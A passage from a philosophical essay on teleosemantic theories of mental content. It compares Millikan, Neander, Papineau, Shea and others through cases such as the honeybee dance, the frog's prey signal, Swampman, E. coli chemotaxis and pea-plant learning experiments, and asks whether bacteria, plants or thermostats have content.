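- A producer makes R for a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together.
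- R belongs to a set of possible signals, and a rule pairs each of them with a state of affairs. The rule pairs R with C.
- On the past occasions that explain why consumers of this kind still exist, the signals agreed with the rule, and this agreement helps to explain how the consumers succeeded.

The third condition rules out arbitrary mappings. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks how much the mapping itself contributes. Some rule will always pair a set of signals with an equally large set of things. We could pair each splash with the number of fish in a distant lake. But agreement with that rule never helped a beaver, whereas diving when there was danger did.

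Past success also explains how an individual splash can be false. If a floating log startles a beaver into slapping its tail, the other beavers dive even though there is no danger. The splash is false because the rule still pairs it with danger.

### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found food returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical comb. In the central part of the dance she runs forward in a straight line, waggling her body. The angle of this run from straight up corresponds to the angle between the sun's direction and the direction of the food. The longer the run lasts, the farther away the food is. The scale varies, but a second for each kilometre is a convenient approximation. The mapping rule is then:

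*compass bearing of food = compass bearing of sun + angle of run clockwise from vertical*

*distance of food ≈ 1 kilometre × duration of run in seconds*

Suppose the sun is at 150 degrees, a little east of south, and the bee runs for half a second at 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The food is at 190 degrees, about 500 metres away. If she turned her run another 10 degrees to the right, the bearing would change to 200 degrees. Perhaps no bee has performed exactly this dance before, but, like the chameleon's new colour, it gets a derived function from the system that produced it.

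The consumers are the bees that follow the dance and fly out to forage. Responding to dances in this way led their ancestors to food because the food was where the rule placed it. So the dance means there is food at that place. If someone removes the food while the bee is still dancing, her dance is false, although nothing has gone wrong inside her.

Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for discovering the waggle dance's code, but some biologists doubted that recruits used it to find their way. In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tracked recruits with harmonic radar, which picks up a tiny transponder on the bee's back. The feeder was about 200 metres east of the hive. Recruits leaving the hive flew roughly that distance and direction before they began to search. The researchers caught other recruits at the hive entrance and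 released them as much as 250 metres away. These bees flew much the same course from where they were released, so they ended up in the wrong place. A bee released 250 metres south-west of the hive would finish about 250 metres south-west of the feeder. The displaced bees can't have been following the feeder's scent or another bee.

The dance was true, because the food was exactly where the rule placed it relative to the hive. The recruit failed to find it because she started from somewhere else, whereas her ancestors started from the hive when the dance helped them. Millikan's theory can therefore distinguish a false signal from a true one that leads to failure for another reason.

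Bees may also get more from a dance than a flying instruction. Later radar tracking, with release sites farther away, found that displaced recruits tended to search towards the food's real location, as though they had combined the dance with their memory of the landscape. In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structure*, Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) tracked experienced foragers that had never visited the area around the feeder, and concluded that recruits expect the landmarks that guided the dancer there. If bees can use a dance to work out a route from an unexpected starting point, we have more reason to treat it as giving the food's location, and not merely as an instruction to fly a certain way.

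None of this requires a bee to intend anything, so dances differ from the speech that Grice analysed. Millikan suggests that dancers don't understand their own dances. The dancers return to the food by the roundabout route that first led them to it, while their recruits fly straight there.

### False alarms and lucky successes

Unlike Dretske, Millikan doesn't require a guarantee, only that a signal agreed with its rule often enough to benefit its consumers. This allows for signals that are usually false. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau asks us to suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. Say that only 5 calls in 100 coincide with an eagle. If looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit and escaping from an eagle raises it by 1,000, then 100 glances lose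 100 units and 5 escapes gain 5,000. Selection would preserve the system because of those 5 escapes. The call would mean "eagle" even though it was false 95 times in 100, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

This improves on information-based theories, which define a state's content by its causes. Millikan and Papineau instead define it by what has to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed. A monkey doesn't benefit from hiding from a cloud, so the state that makes it hide doesn't represent a cloud, even if a cloud caused it.

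Critics reply that evolution selects for success, which doesn't always require truth. A thirsty monkey might set out for a stream that has dried up and come across a pool on the way. Papineau convincingly answers that the monkey's thirst has served its purpose, but the belief that there was water in the stream has not served its own, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

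Useful illusions are a harder case. Suppose that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this belief evolved because it encourages them to be enterprising. It then benefits them precisely when it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions. It raises self-esteem, and it guides people towards what they want. If someone enters a popularity contest to win $100, her belief that she is popular will get her the money only if it is true. Papineau says that only the guiding function fixes content. That is plausible, but it means that selection history alone doesn't settle what a belief is about. We also have to know which of the belief's selected effects counts as its use as a representation.

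### What does the frog's signal mean?

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past. Most are insects, but it will also snap at a pellet. Fodor used the frog in 1990 to argue that selection cannot decide between rival contents. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Snapping at small, dark, moving things was then as useful as snapping at flies. We can describe the function either way, and a content that depends on our choice of description is not a natural fact about the frog.

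The difficulty remains even if we add some pellets to the pond. Selection favours traits for whole chains of effects. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of a new form of haemoglobin that lets antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can climb higher, find better grass and stay healthier. All these effects helped the new form spread. The frog's signal likewise helped frogs detect small, dark, moving things, catch insects, take in nutrients and have offspring.

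Millikan asks what had to be there for the tongue mechanism to feed the frog. It had to be food, so on her account the signal means that there is frog food in a certain place. Neander asks what selection shaped the visual system to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. She concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving.

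Papineau borrows the idea of a specific function from Neander's earlier work. A heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Pumping is the heart's specific function because a failure to pump is a fault in the heart, whereas a failure to circulate oxygen may be a fault in the lungs. Papineau argues that the frog's prey-catching system has likewise done its job once it catches an insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. He takes the signal within that system to mean "flying insect". He used to think the signal's content was indeterminate, because one could also treat it as part of a larger system for filling the stomach or getting nutrients into the blood. He now argues that we identify the signal only when we divide the prey-catching system itself into parts.

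Three unusual snacks show how far the proposals differ. The last is a scrap of dark meat that an experimenter dangles on a thread.

| Content of the signal | Pellet | Indigestible fly | Scrap of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | false | false | true |
| Flying insect | false | true | false |
| Small, dark, moving thing | true | true | true |

Each proposed content allows for error, even Neander's. Frogs with damage to a brain area called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and on her theory they misrepresent these large objects as small. She also argued that the content she proposes suits the science of vision, in which the brain represents the visible features of things before it represents anything deeper. Millikan's content fits less well with that science. It also threatens to become absurdly specific, because a frog gained nothing from catching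 an infected fly, or any fly at all if a crow was about to eat the frog, so the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could have that content only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it is not. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the producer can detect, which was Neander's starting point.

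A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski tests the theories further. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and the snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in this state, so they climb hills each morning to see the sunrise. The snorf can't follow them, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means roughly "no snorf this way", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means "red".

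Papineau thinks our intuition depends on adding something to the story. We imagine that the kimu have general-purpose vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If they did, the only condition that ensured success in all these activities might well be the presence of red, and his theory would agree that the state meant "red". If the state does nothing except lead them away from predators, "no predators" is not such a strange reading.

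This may explain why the frog is so hard to interpret. According to Papineau, frogs seem to have no central system for making decisions. They use separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from threats, and damage to the visual system can affect one ability without the others. The prey signal guides only one kind of behaviour, so its uses give us little basis for choosing between "food" and "insect". An animal that can approach the same object, avoid it, hide it or show it to its young gives us more evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman argued similarly in 2021 that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is mild, like vagueness, and need not extend to human beliefs.

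This kind of indeterminacy is a limited problem. Some people are certainly bald, even though "bald" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, on all the proposals, the frog's signal concerns something in front of the frog and would be false if a fault set it off when nothing was there. The proposals differ about pellets because they connect content to function by different rules, and nobody has yet shown which rule is right. If the choice between rules were a matter of taste, Fodor would have a point, because people would be supplying part of the content. Neander's best argument is that one rule gives a better explanation of frog vision than the others.

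### Why the fly and not the light?

Millikan has a simple solution to the problem of distal content, which Dretske's magnetosome example raised. Light and retinal images don't feed frogs, so agreement with them doesn't explain the tongue mechanism's success.

Neander could not use this solution, since she defined content by what a sensory system responds to, and the frog's visual system responds to the light as well as the fly. In 2013 and 2017 she therefore set two conditions. A sensory state R means C, and not some nearer item such as a pattern of light, if:

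- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer item, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog responds to the light in order to respond to the fly, not the other way round. This asymmetry resembles the one in Fodor's theory, but here selection explains where it comes from.

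Critics have asked whether the second condition fits Neander's basic idea. Schulte defended its consistency in 2018 and 2022, but argued that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and perhaps in real ones, such as smell, and he has proposed a modified theory. Ganson (2021) pointed out that the brain judges distance partly from cues that tend to accompany certain distances but aren't caused by them. If a state can be about only what causes it, a state based on such cues can't be about distance. Theories like Millikan's avoid this objection, because an animal that leaps the right distance benefits from a correct estimate however its brain arrives at one. This counts in their favour, even if Neander's theory does better on the kimu.

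### From signals to beliefs

A belief doesn't have one characteristic behaviour, as the frog's signal does. Someone who believes there is food in the fridge may open it, lock it or ignore it, depending on what she wants. For creatures like us, Papineau therefore starts with desires. A desire's content is the result it has the function of bringing about, so the content of a desire for food is that one gets food. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If hunger and some belief B together make you go to the fridge, B is the belief that there is food in it, because food in the fridge is what will make the trip succeed.

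The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties. Going to the fridge also depends on beliefs about where it is and whether you can walk there. Papineau answers that we can isolate the content of one belief by comparing the different sets of beliefs to which it belongs. Success may also depend on conditions about which you have no beliefs, such as the strength of gravity. And people want things that no selection process can have rewarded, such as changing the past. Papineau could reply that such desires recombine concepts that got their content in simpler ones, much as new dances recombine directions and distances. But nobody has worked this out in detail, so for now the theory is more convincing for hunger and thirst than for the wish to change the past.

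### Shea's theory

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) changes this approach in several ways. Millikan's model needs a separate producer and consumer, but brain areas often send signals back and forth, which can make it impossible to tell the two apart. Shea looks instead at what a whole system achieves and how its internal parts help it do so, for example how a rat's internal parts help it find its way to food.

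The rat's success has to be robust, which means that it reaches the food in response to various inputs and in various conditions, such as when it starts from a different corner or finds one path blocked. Some process must also have stabilised this outcome. Shea allows natural selection, as Millikan does, and learning, as Dretske does, but he adds persistence, since reaching food may have helped this very rat to stay alive. Reaching food is then a function of the rat's navigation system, because the effects of reaching food in the past help to explain why the system is still there.

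Finally, the system must achieve this outcome through internal parts whose relations to the world it can exploit. Some of these relations are correlations, as when a state tends to occur when a landmark is present. Others are structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when it is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate together. If the rat chooses a route by activating these cells in sequence, its success depends on whether the order of the cells matches the layout of the ground. If someone then puts a wall across the route, the two no longer match and the rat has misrepresented its surroundings.

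A match alone isn't enough for representation. The cracks in a ceiling might happen to match the streets of a town, but they don't represent the town if nothing uses them to navigate it. Shea's account therefore needs both functions, which determine what counts as success, and exploitable relations, which explain how the system achieves it.

Shea's theory therefore gives content a clear role in explanation. We can predict which way the rat will turn from which cells fired, but to explain why it so often reaches the food, we also have to mention how the cells correspond to the ground. Some critics object that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet, or that they don't mark an important difference between systems that represent and systems that don't. And because he still relies on the conditions for success, he may face Millikan's difficulty with infected flies and crows.

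### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory his heart has no function and his brain states aren't about anything. Most people find this hard to believe.

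Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and accepted the consequence. In *On Swampkinds* (2014, first published in 1996), she argues that the dispute is about more than the word "thought". She defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about some by studying others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and similar pressures keep them alike. Humans form a real kind for the same sort of reason. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, since they have the same physical structure. But no real kind includes you and Swampman unless it includes every physical object, because the accident that produced Swampman could just as well have produced an elephant, the Eiffel Tower or anything else.

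One could object that if humans salivate, Davidson probably salivates, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan grants the inference but thinks it holds only because we have stipulated that Swampman is a copy of Davidson, not because anything in nature connects Swampman with the human species. Psychology studies members of that species and what their organs are for. She argues that Swampman's brain isn't for anything, so thinking is no more its function than making good soup for a cannibal.

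This shows that Swampman isn't human in the biologist's sense. It shows less clearly that he can't think, since thinkers might form a wider kind whose members need not share ancestors. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, also disputes Millikan's conclusion, arguing that a thought experiment like Swampman can illustrate how scientists reason even if it isn't an example of any scientific kind. Consciousness is a further problem for teleosemantics. If Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, it seems plausible that something can look red to him, and that sounds like a state with content. Defenders of the theory have to deny either that he is conscious or that being conscious implies having content.

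Papineau gave a different reply in 2016. He didn't revise the ordinary concept of representation, and he allowed that we can imagine a Swampman who satisfies it. His theory is about what representation is in the actual world, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O although we can imagine a similar liquid made of something else. Papineau says teleosemantics would be false if a Swampman really appeared and guided his behaviour as successfully as we do. But mechanisms as complicated as the ones that guide our behaviour don't arise by chance, and every real one has a history of selection.

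Schulte objected in 2020 that a universal connection isn't enough. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but nobody thinks that this is what makes it water. H2O is different because it explains why water behaves as it does. The history of a brain state doesn't seem to explain its present behaviour, since Swampman's states would behave just like Davidson's without that history. Papineau answered in 2022 that Schulte had considered too narrow a range of kinds, and that a shared history can also unite a kind. But he admitted that history may add little to our understanding of how representations work today, and that analysing content in terms of functions that don't depend on history can be productive.

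Some philosophers have taken that course. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping from its first beat. This account has critics, and it has to explain which of the many things that would help an organism count as functions of its parts. Shea's theory is a compromise. Swampman's states would have no content when he appeared, but they would begin to acquire it as soon as they had helped him learn something or stay alive.

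## Do bacteria, plants and thermostats have content on these accounts?

Critics object that function-based theories deny Swampman thoughts he seems to have, and also that they give content to things that plainly have none. According to Hegarty (2021), in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 1995 that on Millikan's theory saliva represents food. Glands in the mouth produce saliva, and the rest of the digestive system uses it. Evolution fitted the glands and the digestive system to each other, and saliva helped with digestion only when there was food in the mouth. On the theory, then, a flow of saliva would mean that there is food in the mouth, and if a picture of a lemon made your mouth water, your saliva would falsely represent food as being there.

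Saliva is one of several such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably attributes representations to every living thing, and Shea's seems to attribute them to many plants, bacteria and other single-celled organisms.

Thermostats also appear to meet Millikan's conditions. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip is a producer and the switch a consumer, and thermostats are still made because closing the switch in cold rooms has kept people warm. But the strip has its function only because people wanted warm rooms, so its content is derived at best. Information-based theories make no such exception. Fodor admitted in 1990 that they might give thermometers and thermostats underived content, but he did not think this was a reason to reject the theories. A bacterium is a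 harder case because it can be just as simple as a thermostat and nobody designed it.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which lasts about a second. When motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. It can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. For the amino acid aspartate, the mechanism works like this:

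1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind aspartate, which makes an enzyme attached to them less active.
2. This enzyme adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate makes the motors reverse. When the enzyme is less active, the motors reverse less often and the current run lasts longer. The effect reaches the motors in about two tenths of a second.
3. Other enzymes slowly attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and the tags restore the first enzyme's activity. This takes seconds, or longer after a large change. The tags serve as a memory, because their number depends on how much aspartate there was a few seconds ago.
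4. The rate of tumbling therefore depends on the difference between present and past. Roughly speaking, it reflects the last second compared with the three seconds before.

Suppose runs towards the food last 1.3 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. At 25 micrometres a second, one average run in each direction leaves the cell 7.5 micrometres closer to the food, nearly four times its own length.

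In 1972 the biochemists Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella* bacteria compare concentrations over time, not between the two ends of the cell. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a uniform solution with a higher concentration of an attractant. No direction was better than any other, but the cells swam smoothly, as if heading towards food, until their chemical memory adjusted to the new concentration.

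Millikan's and Neander's theories differ on whether those bacteria were mistaken, as they did on the frog. On Millikan's theory, a low level of CheY with phosphate means "better this way", because longer runs benefited the cell through conditions usually being better further ahead. In the even solution, this was false. On Neander's rule, the same low level means that the attractant has risen at the receptors, which was true. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau concluded that states simpler than beliefs and desires have content only relative to a system, so their content varies with the system we take them to belong to.

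### What does representation add to the chemistry?

The four steps explain why a cell tumbles when it does without reference to truth or falsity. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that in such cases we should stop there. We can say that the bacterium is sensitive to aspartate and that this sensitivity has a biological function, but he thinks that giving its states conditions of accuracy would explain nothing more. Michael Rescorla takes the same view of the magnetotactic bacteria that Dretske discussed. He also thinks that when biologists describe the honeybee's dance as encoding or representing a location, we can restate their claims in terms of correlations and biological functions.

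Burge also separates representation from function because we judge biological functions by practical success and representations by accuracy. He thinks a theory that reduces one to the other leaves no reason for psychological explanations.

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey similarly argued that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one within the system. It is not enough that one thing reliably triggers the state and the state reliably causes another. When a mouse steps on the plate of a mousetrap, the plate moves and releases the spring, but we can understand the trap without supposing that the plate is about mice. The same seems to be true of CheY. Aspartate changes the amount of phosphate on CheY, which changes the motors. A mechanical relay could do what CheY does, even though it is natural to call CheY a messenger.

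Ramsey himself models a representation as a stand-in for what it represents. A walker who plans a route on a map uses the map in place of the streets, and his success depends on whether the two match. Ramsey tries to describe this use mechanically, without anything inside the system that has to understand the map. Otherwise, we would need another representation to explain that understanding, and so on without end.

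By this standard the methyl groups are a better candidate than CheY. The earlier concentration of aspartate no longer exists, and the cell can respond to the change only because something inside it preserves a trace of that concentration. This trace may be too slight to count as a model, but it is hard to say exactly what it lacks, and plants make the difficulty worse. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that Ramsey's account applies to the internal clocks of plants. Such a clock keeps a roughly daily rhythm even in continuous darkness, so the plant's chemistry can follow it when there is no sunlight. Ramsey accepts that his account covers plants, which is easy for him because he doubts that cognitive science needs most of the representations it talks about.

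### Artiga's defence of the liberal result

A liberal can also simply accept that bacteria have representations. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, defends this for many states that respond to a specific cue and have a specific effect. He reconstructs the argument from chemistry as follows:

- A state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something.
- We can fully explain these simple states by their causes, correlations and functions.
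- If we can fully explain a state without mentioning representation, calling it a representation explains nothing.
- Therefore these states are not representations.

Artiga rejects the third step. According to teleosemantics, being a representation *consists in* having certain functions, so explaining a state by those functions already explains it as a representation. Similarly, explaining why ice floats by describing how H2O molecules arrange themselves doesn't show that water is irrelevant. The two explanations would compete only if they were independent, and according to teleosemantics they aren't. So the argument assumes that teleosemantics is false, when it was supposed to give us a reason to think so.

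This reply works against the argument as Artiga states it. It also shows that anyone who uses that argument against bacteria risks ruling out human beliefs too. Neuroscientists may one day give a complete physical explanation of how people reach for a drink, and few would conclude that nobody believes anything. But Schulte, in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019), answers that Artiga has mistaken this argument for the real explanatory challenge. Liberals certainly have a harder task, which is to show what we gain by treating a bacterium's states as representations. I could define "represents" so that a mousetrap's plate represents mice, and then point out that my definition reduces to springs and levers. The two explanations would not compete, but nobody would have learned anything about mousetraps.

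Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* argues, with crickets as one example, that what a neuron indicates helps to explain what the animal does. Bats hunt crickets by echolocation. Receptor cells in the cricket's ear that respond best to high frequencies, including ultrasound, activate a neuron called AN2, and when AN2 fires the cricket steers away. Dretske distinguished between what triggers behaviour and what explains why an animal is wired to behave that way. A burst of ultrasound explains why AN2 fires now. To explain why AN2 is connected to steering at all, we have to mention that it tended to fire when bats were present, because crickets that steered away at those moments left more descendants.

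Dretske did not accept this for unlearned behaviour. He argued that natural selection explains which traits are common in a population but not why any individual has them. Similarly, if Clyde goes out only with redheads, that explains why he chose a girlfriend with red hair, but not why her hair is red. Artiga replies that philosophers have largely abandoned this view of selection.

We can give the same explanation for *E. coli*. Low CheY makes runs longer *because* in the past it coincided with improving conditions. But Burge could accept all of this as a statement about biological function. Calling a signal "false" adds something only if it differs from saying that the signal led to failure. The two can differ in *E. coli*, as they did for the displaced bees, since a cell whose signal is true may still meet a virus on the way to the food. The distinction helps biologists say which successes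 the system explains and which were accidents, but the benefit is small because the signal has only one use and little else in the cell depends on it.

Artiga also claims that attributing content to simple detectors guides research. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests something similar about plants: treating them as cognitive may be more useful for directing research to particular abilities and their causes than for deciding whether plants are really cognitive. This is a sensible reason for biologists to use the vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether the vocabulary is literally true. Biologists have also learned a great deal by asking what an organ was "designed" for, though organs have no designer.

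### Drawing the line higher

Other philosophers want a threshold that excludes bacteria. Fodor proposed one in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). Paramecia are single-celled organisms that respond to properties such as heat and acidity. These properties figure in laws of nature, so a law can connect the property directly with the response. People can also respond selectively to properties that figure in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt, one of Fodor's examples. No law of physics or chemistry is about crumpled shirts as such, and they don't all affect the eye in one distinctive way. To recognise one, a person has to detect other properties, such as shape and colour, and infer from them what the thing is. Fodor thought that we need mental representations to explain this kind of response.

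A dog that recognises its owner's coat presumably passes this test, while *E. coli* and thermostats fail it. But it is often unclear which property an animal is responding to. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The property of being a dead nestmate figures in no basic law, but the ants respond to chemical cues. When researchers put extract of dead ants on living pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Deciding whether an ant responds to death or only to a smell is already close to deciding what its state is about.

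Artiga contrasts these ants with the piping plover, a shorebird that performs a distracting display when a predator comes near its nest. The bird's response varies with the intruder's distance from the nest, its line of approach and the level of threat. If a predator was coming, many different sights and sounds could have produced the same display. Sterelny argued that a good explanation of the plover's behaviour therefore has to mention the predator, whereas an explanation of the ant's can stop at the chemical. He attributed representations only to the plover. Artiga replies that the contrast might instead show that both animals have representations, the plover's about a predator and the ant's about a chemical.

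Burge holds that perception begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing as keeping the same size, shape, colour or other property while its effect on the senses changes. Suppose 100 units of light fall on white paper indoors and 2,000 on a lump of coal in the sun. If the paper reflects 90 per cent and the coal 5 per cent, the paper sends out 90 units and the coal 100. Yet the paper looks white and the coal black, so the visual system must separate the effect of the surface from that of the lighting. Burge counts the resulting state as perception because it is about the surface and can be wrong about it even when the eye has registered the light perfectly. He thinks perception may extend as far as spiders and their relatives.

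*E. coli* shows something superficially similar. It responds to a rise in aspartate whether the background concentration is low or high, because its receptors adapt. But adaptation only cancels out the background. The aspartate is already touching the cell, and the mechanism doesn't compute the properties of anything further away.

Burge intended constancy as an alternative to reductive theories, but Schulte (2015) built it into teleosemantics. On his version, a sensory state represents only if the system that produces it has a constancy mechanism, and other kinds of representation depend on sensory ones. He tries to describe this mechanism without using the notion of content. Selected functions still explain how the state can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Butlin (2020) offers another restrictive version, which requires the consumer to have one set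 of processes that generates the behaviour and another that coordinates it with the surroundings.

Schulte's theory shows that one can appeal to natural selection without attributing representations to bacteria, so the objection that teleosemantics is too broad doesn't refute teleosemantics as a whole. The theory also fits what seemed persuasive about human vision. But its defenders need to explain why constancy turns a functional signal into a representation, rather than just giving a representation a more distant object. Artiga's answer to Sterelny applies here too. Even the exclusion of plants is open to some doubt, because Morgan argued in 2018 that Burge's account, like Ramsey's, applies to plants' internal clocks.

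Fred Adams sets a still higher threshold, arguing in 2018 that cognition requires content at the level of concepts. If you feel a room getting warmer, you are also sensing that the average energy of its molecules is increasing, because that is what warming is. But you can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Adams holds that plants and bacteria process information of the kind you sense in the warming room, but have no states that mean things outside them in the way a thought does. Segundo-Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams has compared plants to garage doors.

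Adams thinks that biologists who call plants cognitive have changed the subject, because the word has a narrower meaning in cognitive science. That is doubtful, since cognitive scientists also study how a fielder catches a high ball by running to keep it steady in his field of vision, which he can do without thinking about its path. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply to Adams by pointing to analogies between plant and animal behaviour and to the nervous-like vascular system of plants. These analogies can't show that plants have concepts, but they could show that a capacity is worth studying alongside animal cognition even if it doesn't involve concepts.

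### Could a pea plant pass a learning test?

On Dretske's account, by contrast, only systems that can learn have content, and whether plants can learn is a question for experiment. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They trained seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days, turning on a fan before a light in either the same arm of the maze or the opposite one. They then tested the seedlings with the fan alone. When the fan and light had been in the same arm, 62 per cent grew towards the fan. When they had been in opposite arms, 69 per cent grew away from it. Seedlings tested without the fan grew towards the side where the light had last been, so the training seemed to have overridden an inherited tendency.

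Kasey Markel followed the same procedure in 2020 with a larger sample, and whoever scored the results did not know how each plant had been trained. The fan did not reliably affect which way the seedlings grew. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. One positive result and one failed replication with a stronger design do not establish that peas learn in this way.

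If the original result were correct, some state of the seedling would have come to guide its growth because the fan had been a sign of light. When the fan blew and no light followed, we might say that the seedling had been wrong. But the seedling still wouldn't clearly meet Dretske's conditions. The seedlings grew into an arm only after training, so growing towards the fan, unlike the rat's lever-pressing, had not previously been rewarded. Learning one sign also falls far short of the open-ended learning he required in 1986. Some plants could therefore meet a learning threshold, but conditioning with a fan would not be enough to show that they do.

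### A continuum instead of a line

Some philosophers who start from biology rather than the human case think it is a mistake to look for a single high threshold for intentionality. On one such view, intentionality comes in degrees, and it is stronger the further into the future an organism's states can direct its behaviour. Some wild yeast starts preparing to feed on galactose up to 3.8 hours before glucose, its preferred sugar, runs out. The preparation uses energy before it brings any benefit, and if the glucose level dips only briefly, the yeast has prepared for a shortage that doesn't come. Human beliefs and plans are at the strong end, and they can concern events years away and need not lead to any action.

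On this view, a simple reflex or the ordinary regulation of a cell's chemistry has no content, because it only reacts to what has already happened. Thermostats and today's robots have none either, because they have no metabolism to keep stable. A run, or stretch of straight swimming, by *E. coli* is a less clear case, because it responds to a change that has just taken place but helps the bacterium only if conditions go on improving.

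The continuum is an attractive way to describe how cognition might have evolved, but it doesn't explain why anticipating the future should produce content. The yeast's response to falling glucose has a function and can be wasteful, but we need a further theory, such as Millikan's, to explain why we should call it false. The requirement of a metabolism also needs defending. If a robot had to keep all its parts working to survive and learned to anticipate threats to them, its lack of a metabolism would seem to be only a difference in materials.

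The proposals differ as follows. The thermostat column concerns original content only.

| What a state needs | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Pea plant | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer and consumer with selected functions (Millikan) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Anticipation in a living thing (continuum view) | no | yes, for some states | yes, for some states | yes |
| A function acquired by learning (Dretske) | no | no | unproven | yes |
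| Response to properties in no law (Fodor) | no | no | no | probably |
| Perceptual constancy (Burge, Schulte) | no | no | no, though Morgan disputes it | yes |
| Conceptual content (Adams) | no | no | no | only if dogs have concepts |

None of these thresholds is defined in terms of humans or language. Adams's comes closest to limiting content to humans, but to limit it that way he would also have to argue that no other animal has concepts.

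### Hegarty's dilemma

Over-breadth causes special trouble for naturalists who hoped that a theory of content would also explain what a mind is. Many of them accept a modern version of Brentano's thesis, on which a state is mental if and only if it has underived content. Hegarty argues that this leaves them with two unwelcome options:

- If they keep the thesis, any theory that gives content to plants makes some states of plants mental. Hegarty regards this as a form of eliminativism, since it abandons the ordinary category of the mental and leaves it unclear what psychologists are supposed to study.
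- If they reject the thesis, plants can have content without having minds. But then naturalists have explained only content, and they still have to say what makes a state mental.

The charge of eliminativism is too strong. When chemists discovered that rusting and burning are both reactions with oxygen, they placed fire in a wider class without denying that it exists, and people could still study what was special about it. A naturalist who finds content in plants could treat psychology the same way. But the naturalist would then be admitting that content alone doesn't distinguish what psychologists study, which is close to Hegarty's second option.

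The modern thesis combines two claims, that every mental state has underived content and that every state with underived content is mental. Only the second causes the trouble, and a liberal does best to give it up openly while keeping the first. Fodor already separates a theory of content from a theory of what mental states do, which implies that a state can have content without being mental. A belief has content, but it is a belief because of how it interacts with desires, perceptions and other beliefs. The signal in *E. coli* has no such interactions, so one can hold that it is sometimes false without holding that the bacterium has a mind.

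Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, proposes that a whole organism can be directed at things around it without representing them. A bacterium could then be directed at food, but only a creature with the right kind of nervous system could be directed at something that doesn't exist. This captures the sense in which *E. coli* seeks aspartate, but it gives the bacterium no states that can be false. In Chisholm and Dretske's terms, the bacterium therefore lacks the feature that was hard to explain. Burge keeps the link between content and mind but gives up the demand for a reduction, because he thinks perceptual psychology is a successful science that can treat representation as a basic notion.

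As Hegarty describes, the liberal must then add something to content to get a mental state, and this addition must not apply to plants as well. Ramsey's account of use shows how easily it can. Hegarty suggests asking whether the subject has conscious access to the state. That would exclude saliva and plant clocks, but it would also exclude the unconscious processing by which the visual system separates coal from sunlight, which is among the best explained parts of psychology.

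## Is intentionality a human notion that people merely apply to other things?

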